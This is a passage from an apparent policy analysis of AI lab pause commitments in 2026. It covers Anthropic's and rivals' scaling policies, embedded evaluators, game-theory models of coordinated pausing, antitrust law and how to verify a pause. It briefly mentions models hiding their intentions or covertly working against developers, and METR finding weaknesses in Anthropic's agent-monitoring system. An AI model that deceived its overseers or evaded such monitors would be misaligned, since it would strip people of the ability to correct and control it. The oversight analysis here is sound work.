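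Häggström calls his assumptions optimistic, and one of them, that no progress happens during the wait, is very generous to Anthropic. Researchers can carry on with the previous model, so the delay depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays progress by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Research with the new model | Six waits of 14 days | Six waits of 60 days | Six waits of 90 days |
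|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible without it | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |
| Twice as fast as with the old one | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| 10% faster than with the old one | 8 days | 33 days | 49 days |

So the 14-day rule slows progress even less than Häggström says, unless each model is a huge improvement on the last. A longer wait could prevent each model from helping to build the next. If a lab finishes a frontier model every two months, a 14-day wait leaves more than six weeks for each model to help build its successor. With a 60-day wait, the next model is finished by the time the lab may use the current one for this research.

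The wait also gives human researchers time to study a new model before it shapes its successors. Two weeks is enough to run prepared tests or, judging by OpenAI's September pause, to repair a known gap in a network. That is very little time to find out whether a model has learned to hide its intentions. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic just to measure the company's pace and look for its causes.

The best reply to Häggström is that a short trial gives Anthropic practice at applying the rule, which Amodei calls an experiment and "a first small step". Anthropic will have to decide when a model's training ends, which projects count as capabilities research and how to keep the model out of them. It's better to discover loopholes in a two-week trial than in a compulsory three-month wait. Staff could, for example, use a nearly finished version of the model before the 14 days begin, or label capabilities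 research as safety research.

But others can learn from the trial only if Anthropic shows them what happened. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. The need for practice also justifies a short wait only at the beginning, so Anthropic should say after how many models it will lengthen the wait, or what result would persuade it to.

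The six-week pretraining delay is harder to dismiss. Amodei calls it substantial because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That explains how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, but not whether it's long enough. Six weeks is enough to move staff and finish security projects already under way, but not to build protections that take years. The initial length therefore matters less than whether Anthropic extends the delay in January if the work is unfinished.

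Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism is more useful than a complaint about how many days the pauses lasted, because OpenAI's 11-day stop in September probably achieved more than a longer one with no stated task would have.

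### Catching up after a pause

A pause can leave an overhang, a bigger jump in capability that may follow when large training runs resume. The size of the jump depends partly on how much research continues during the pause. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research will make up for some, but not all, of its pretraining delay.

If a share r of normal progress continues during a pause of w weeks, the lab loses (1 − r) × w weeks of normal progress. For example, if half of normal progress continues during a six-week pause, the lab loses three weeks.

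Progress that continues during a pause makes the next model a larger step up from the last one. Suppose a lab's models gain 15.5 points a year on a capability index and it trains a new one every four months, so each step is about 5.2 points. After a three-month pause in which progress continues at half its usual rate, the next step is about 7.1 points, more than a third larger. Tests and safeguards that suited the last model are then more likely to fail on the new one.

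The pause can still be worthwhile, because the lab reaches each level later than it otherwise would and its safety researchers get three extra months. It helps if safeguards improve in that time by more than the larger step requires, and moving capabilities staff to safety work makes that more likely. Stopping small-scale research as well would shrink the catch-up, but it would be much harder to enforce and would halt some useful safety work.

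A gradual restart is more practical. OpenAI took this approach in August, when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. The restart clause could require it:

In the first large run after a stop, the lab tests the model each time it expects a gain of three points on the capability index, and continues the run only if the safety case still covers the model.

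With a step of 7.1 points, the lab would have to test the model twice before the end of the run. This slows the run a little, but the lab stays within about three points of the last model it checked, if it forecasts the gains accurately.

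## Making a company keep to its own criteria

A company that has written sound triggers and restart conditions can still reinterpret or delete them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether companies keep voluntary rules, because it once contained the industry's best-known promise to pause, which lasted 29 months.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if those weren't ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this commitment as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic's announcement of the policy said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case. The wording was firmer by 2025, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* opened by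 describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an escape clause, and Williams and Freund describe how it changed between versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. According to the text thezvi quotes, Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation.

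### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model's weights moved to the industry list. Anthropic wrote of the measures on that list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also dropped a promise to make a full safety argument once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher.

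In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is continuing, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard a rival adopts, if it could do so at similar cost. It kept its existing safeguards. In April, it added that it might consider pausing even where its two delay clauses didn't apply, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

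Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Kaplan told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky also blamed the old policy's bad incentives, and said he had always expected voluntary commitments to work mainly by leading to regulation.

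Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. One said that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for giving that impression. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. thezvi agreed, and argued that the broken promise would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another later.

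Williams and Freund also came to accept the change, after reacting negatively at first. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

That is a good argument for honesty, but the argument from competition is weaker than it looks. The old policy's escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The main change is that Anthropic no longer has to justify falling below a high standard. It now starts from a lower one, and has to meet the higher one only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are meeting it too.

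### Pause clauses at other companies

The table compares Anthropic's policy with frameworks that four rivals published in 2025. Some wording may have changed since then, because OpenAI was rewriting its framework in autumn 2026.

| Company | When it would stop | Room to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It has a clear lead, or all its competitors have contained the risks and it hasn't | It judges both conditions itself; otherwise it would only "strongly consider" pausing |
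| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Available safeguards may not be enough for a model that has set off an alert | A halt is only one possible response, and the company may not follow the framework if others don't adopt similar rules |
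| Meta (February 2025) | A model reaches the critical risk level and Meta can't reduce the risk | Only dangers that the model would uniquely make possible count |
| xAI (August 2025) | Keeping a system running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The clause covers shutting down a running system, not pausing training |

Under the conditions of its competitor clause, OpenAI must announce any change to its safeguards, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attacks and a rival's stop 90%, OpenAI could go down to 91% and still be ahead, though nine times as many attacks would get through. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

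Meta's wording can have a similar effect without any announcement. Once a rival releases a model that can do the same damage, Meta's model is no longer the only one that makes that damage possible.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved technical problems.

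Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents rather than behaviour, and that scoring involves judgement. The study came out two months before Anthropic, whose document scored highest, withdrew its promise to pause, so even the top-scoring document was a poor guide to what the company would do.

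### Who inside the company can say no?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and so can in principle block them. But the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and the policy has no procedure for when they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy and helps to propose changes to it. Even this arrangement is unusual. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. A stronger rule would let either the officer or the chief executive stop the work alone, and require both to approve restarting it.

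The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on what competitors are doing, but they may not get to use that power until a model is already in use, because the policy lets Anthropic start using a model internally between reports and review the decision afterwards. The board also approves changes to the policy, so it can remove the duty to pause instead of enforcing it. Anthropic has to consult the trust about such changes but doesn't need its consent.

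Risk Reports require Anthropic to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and to admit if its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Williams and Freund doubt that such an admission would cause as much alarm as a broken promise to pause. For a report to stop anything, someone with power over the company would have to read it and act on it.

Employees can report breaches anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence safety concerns. A complaint can start an investigation, but it doesn't stop a training run in the meantime. It also has to concern a breach of the policy, and since February, continuing without adequate safeguards often doesn't breach the policy.

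Until July, Anthropic was due to give the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now guarantees them to at least 200 people and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. The security motive was reasonable, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version omits something important.

### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. One reason to embed evaluators is that outsiders have usually tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Another is that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use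 of a model, and testing the finished model reveals little about those.

In an exercise that METR (2026) described in March, it worked inside Anthropic to attack the company's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and the company had patched some by the time METR wrote about them.

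In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a White House accord on using independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

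In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a better arrangement with METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their findings. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

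OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, to look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
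- METR is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a much broader survey, including an analysis of internal incidents.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which is closer to contract work than to oversight.

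The assessors can't see OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is what someone enforcing a pause would most need to know. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, recalled that nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman's promise. OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, and thezvi worries that the firings will discourage other staff from speaking openly to assessors.

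Anthropic's arrangement with METR is clearly stronger, though *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that neither lab has delivered fully employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place permanently inside large banks. But those inspectors report to an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run.

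### "Not a safe AI company"

If nobody can force a company to keep a promise, the main penalty for breaking it is a damaged reputation. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and other signatories published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The text, in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for rules that served its interests.

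The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatures. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* lists the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and a co-founder of Hugging Face among the signatories. It reports that both supporters of faster AI progress and people who want to slow it down signed. The dropped pause commitment was one of their complaints.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Twelve days later, Amodei defended the company's record in an essay that he did not present as a reply. He admitted "many mistakes" but wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announced a pretraining delay that day, but Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October, so it wasn't a response to the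 statement.

The statement is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but adds little to what was known about the safety of its models. The loss of trust didn't stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion. Reputation may matter more to the researchers a lab wants to hire. Amodei says rivals copy a safety practice once a few candidates have cited it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.

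The organisers claim in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that this discourages those organisations from criticising the company. Even if that is exaggerated, anyone choosing an embedded evaluator should ask who funds the evaluator's organisation overall, as well as who pays for the review.

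### Telling a binding clause from an aspiration

Seven questions help show whether a clause would constrain a company. The table applies them to Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead and to OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level.

| Question | Anthropic's delay clause | OpenAI's halt clause |
|---|---|---|
| Does it oblige the company to act? | Yes; Anthropic "will delay" | Yes; OpenAI must halt |
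| Could an outsider tell when it applies? | No; it depends on evidence about rivals' future models | Partly; a fivefold pace is measurable, but the cyber threshold is vague |
| Does it specify which work stops? | No; Anthropic delays work "as needed" | Broadly; "further development" |
| Does someone outside the company decide? | No | No |
| Does it still apply if rivals catch up or take risks? | No; it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Partly; OpenAI may relax its safeguards on certain conditions |
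| Does restarting require proof of safety? | Only while the lead lasts, and then a "strong argument" | Not by itself; OpenAI has to specify safeguards, and a separate rule requires it to have them in place |
| Is the company unable to delete it alone? | No | No |

Anthropic's clause is worded as a commitment but is an aspiration. It clearly passes one test of a binding commitment, and the company itself judges whether every condition is met. OpenAI's clause is closer to binding, as OpenAI's precautions with Astra in August showed, but OpenAI also judges its own compliance.

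The last question is the easiest to improve on. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object. A drafter could add:

The company may weaken this clause only after 180 days' public notice, and never while it is assessing whether a model meets the trigger or after a model has met it. The old wording applies until the notice period ends.

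Under this rule, the 2023 promise would have stayed in force until at least 23 August 2026, including the months when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. If the model had reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to pause or openly invoke its escape clause. A company could still delete the notice period, so it belongs in a document that the company can't change alone, such as a contract with its evaluator. Amodei accepts the general point. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

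## Pausing when rivals may not

Companies usually defend a weak promise to pause by citing their competitors. Anthropic did so when it withdrew its promise, and several rivals have clauses that let them carry on if others do. A simple two-lab game shows when this is a good defence.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two equally advanced labs, A and B, compete for a market worth 10 units of profit. If both pause or both continue, they get 5 each. If only one pauses, it gets 2 and its rival gets 8. A disaster would cost each lab 20, whichever of them caused it. The chance of one is 20% if both continue, 10% if one does and zero if neither does. Subtracting the expected loss gives these payoffs:

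| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A continues | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by continuing. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation after the Hugging Face attack.

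Pausing alone can still be the right choice. Here it costs a lab 3 units of profit and cuts the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the lab would lose more than 30 units in a disaster. Geoffrey Irving's argument that a lab should stop even if it has to stop alone likewise depends on the danger being great. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so a lab that counts only its own losses will sometimes continue when society would want it to stop.

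The payoffs change if one careless lab is as dangerous as two. If the chance of disaster is 20% whenever anyone continues, a lab that pauses alone gets −2 and its rival gets 4. Each lab prefers to pause if the other does, but should pause only if it is more than 75% sure the other will. Two labs that both want to pause could still race because neither trusts the other. A reliable way for each to check whether the other has paused would solve this problem.

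Checking helps in the original game too. Suppose both labs agree to pause, and each will resume at once if it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 6 if undetected and 1 if caught, while honest pausing is worth 5. On average, cheating is worse than honest pausing once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. But if recursive self-improvement turned a short lead into a permanent one and raised the value of undetected cheating to 30, the chance of detection would have to exceed 86%. An agreement is therefore easier to police before AI can do most of the research. Detection also has to come early enough for the other lab to respond before the cheater has won.

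A lead gives a lab some room to pause without any agreement. If it is L months ahead and wants to stay at least m months ahead, it can pause for

(L − m) / (c − r) months

where c is the rival's pace as a share of normal, and r is the share of the lab's own progress that continues. A lab that is three months ahead and wants to keep one month can stop completely for two months, or for four if half its progress continues. With leads of only a few months, US labs could cover stops like those of 2026, but not the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

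### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way for labs to stop together:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
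4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

Their four versions differ mainly in who has the power to make a lab comply.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes labs comply | Who decides on restarting |
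|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A contract with penalties, which the developers police | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the labs | Contracts with the auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator |

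Alaga and Schuett considered the voluntary version the easiest to introduce but the least desirable. They eventually wanted a legal requirement, and thought the mutual auditor was close to the best compromise until then. The auditor applies one standard to everyone, and labs don't have to rely on what competitors say about themselves. But a lab could still break its contract and pay the penalty, which might be small compared with the profits from a new model.

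Labs could also use the scheme against each other. A leading lab might falsely report a danger to hold its rivals back, and a trailing one might want a pause to catch up. Both are good reasons for an outsider to run the tests. A more basic problem is that the scheme doesn't define which models are "similar" enough to stop. Labs keep their designs secret, so only an auditor with access to all of them could decide.

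In 2026 the first two steps happened without the third. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work after their own incidents, but no rule required a lab to stop because of what another had found. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and the third step would make that a requirement.

### What US competition law allows

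Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pact to slow AI development could fall into the first group, and courts would then be unlikely to accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding.

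Sharing safety information is much less risky. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that their guidance is a useful model for sharing weaknesses and incident reports, but that it doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates.

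| What labs do | Likely position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One lab pauses by its own decision | Lawful |
| Labs share incident reports, weaknesses and defences | Probably lawful if they leave out commercial plans |
| Labs test models together | Probably lawful if they define the project narrowly |
| Labs use one auditor, who warns the others when a model fails | Uncertain, especially if they have all promised to stop |
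| Labs agree on a slower pace, a compute limit or release dates | High risk |
| Labs obey a pause that the law requires | Lawful; they don't need an agreement with one another |

Alaga and Schuett hoped that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the problem, but stressed that they weren't antitrust experts. That may be optimistic, because US courts can treat parallel deals with one intermediary as a single conspiracy if the competitors know they are acting together. A public promise to pause "if our rivals do" also carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has in the past treated public invitations to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted.

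In September, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that the regulation Amodei wants would burden new companies far more than Anthropic.

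Several current and former officials say that labs need no antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and it can already review a proposed collaboration and state whether it intends to challenge it. These assurances cover sharing and testing much better than an agreed slowdown, which labs would need to escape the prisoner's dilemma. They also don't prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

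Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) on 18 September, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and built their case almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Whatever the outcome, the suit gives each lab a reason to record its independent reasons for pausing and to be careful about publicly welcoming a rival's pause.

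### From the June proposal to the November releases

When Anthropic called on 4 June for an option to slow or pause frontier development, its co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz. Anthropic wanted governments and developers to decide together when to slow down, perhaps with rival labs checking that nobody continued in secret. It did not specify what should trigger a slowdown or pause, and it admitted that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous".

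The employees' letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dealt with the same problem. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, propose a threshold or promise to stop work themselves. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* credits this restraint with attracting people who disagreed about the risks or thought it was too early to act. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab.

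The companies were more guarded than their staff. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic welcomed the letter. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment to CNN (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

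Amodei went further in September. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, because no lab can rely on another's promise without a way to check it. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. They could limit training compute, the kinds of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. He thinks regulation would work best, since it also applies to companies that won't cooperate voluntarily.

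Altman agreed the same day. Musk replied that Amodei was "right", according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation within hours. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. Neither list includes anyone from Meta. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. His policy chief then confirmed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

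The labs' release schedules barely reflected this agreement. Anthropic released two frontier models on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Releases are weak evidence about the pace of development, because labs train models months before releasing them. Anthropic did delay its next pretraining run, but that was one company's decision. In early December OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing in public about what a shared limit should measure. Their behaviour fits the game fairly well. Each lab supports a joint slowdown and takes small steps by itself, but none has accepted a large loss without knowing that the others will too.

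### If China carries on

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wants the US to keep its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's government also objected. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that its foreign ministry accused the Americans of fearmongering and "malicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance.

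The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants US labs to slow down only as far as their lead allows. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that he would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and acting against smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). China would therefore have to show restraint while the US kept it behind. That makes a deal harder to reach, but dropping the controls first would shrink the lead that makes an American pause possible.

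Trump's objection is strong against a long halt by the US alone, but the US may be able to pause briefly without losing its lead. In August the AI Futures Project put that lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. Anthropic had accused people linked to Alibaba of trying to copy Claude's abilities through 151 million interactions.

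A rough calculation shows how much delay this allows. Suppose the US leads China by six months, and the lead stays constant while both work at full speed. If Chinese labs would need 12 months to catch up after a US halt, they advance at half the normal pace without new American work to copy. If the US instead slows to half speed, they have half as much new work to copy and advance at about three quarters of the normal pace. The lead then lasts 24 months, by which time American progress is 12 months behind schedule, the same delay as from a year-long halt. Under these assumptions, the US can delay by about 12 months in total, however it spreads the delay out, but would have no lead left at the end. To keep half the lead, it could delay by only about six months.

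The estimate depends heavily on how much Chinese labs copy. If they could advance at full speed alone, a six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months. Alaga and Schuett also thought in 2023 that the fear of China catching up was overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models, a reason that now looks weak.

The AI Futures Project argues that US labs can't yet protect their models from a hostile state, so if they race to build a stronger model, China could steal it. A pause to improve security might leave the US further ahead. This is a good argument for pausing before pretraining, but only if the lab does the security work.

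The two governments have begun to talk about AI. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". A warning sent over the hotline could start a coordinated pause, but the hotline wouldn't let either country check that the other had stopped.

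### Checking that a rival has stopped

Inside the US, embedded evaluators with access to a lab's computing records could do most of this checking. Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's auditors that far, so they would need evidence that is harder to fake. In June, Anthropic judged this task more difficult than nuclear arms control. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, the Los Angeles Times reports.

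Inspectors could start by counting chips, using manufacturers' sales records and visits to data centres. But a small error in the count could hide a large training run. Suppose a secret run needs 10^26 operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second does about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year, so roughly 8,000 chips could finish the run in that time. If a country had a million chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough. Better training methods will keep reducing the number of chips needed. The AI Futures Project calls chips outside an agreement "dark compute" and wants governments to start limiting them now, because chips are harder to count after they have been resold or smuggled.

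Inspectors also have to establish how owners are using the chips they know about. In a large pretraining run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, while serving customers mostly involves smaller groups of chips working separately. Devices on the network cables could measure the difference. Software could also provide cryptographic evidence of what a chip has run without revealing the model, though a government that controls the building might tamper with the hardware.

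Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A lab could even have an outside customer run the attempts and send back the graded results. So inspectors would need to know where the outputs go as well as how busy the chips are, and that could expose customers' private data.

A pause enforced through hardware would rely less on monitoring. Engineers would physically modify chips that can train models so that they could only run existing models, which would let companies keep serving their customers. The AI Futures Project thinks this "inference-only retrofitting" could allow a trustworthy international pause fairly quickly if governments prepared for it. Without preparation, it warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. Retrofitting would not address dark compute, and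 inspectors would have to make sure that nobody reversed the modifications.

Ending an effective pause could also become more dangerous over time. If companies kept installing chips for several years, a country that left the agreement could convert them all back to training and advance very fast. The AI Futures Project proposes deterring this with "mutually assured compute destruction". Limiting the total number of chips would be a less drastic way to reduce the danger, but both countries would have to accept the limit before either knew who would benefit from breaking the agreement.

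## Writing the criteria into law

A legal duty to pause would apply to every lab in a country, so no company would have to trust its rivals or risk an antitrust suit for agreeing with them to pause. As of early December 2026, no American AI law imposes such a duty. The existing laws mostly require companies to publish and follow their own rules.

### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company must follow its framework, publish a report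 with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

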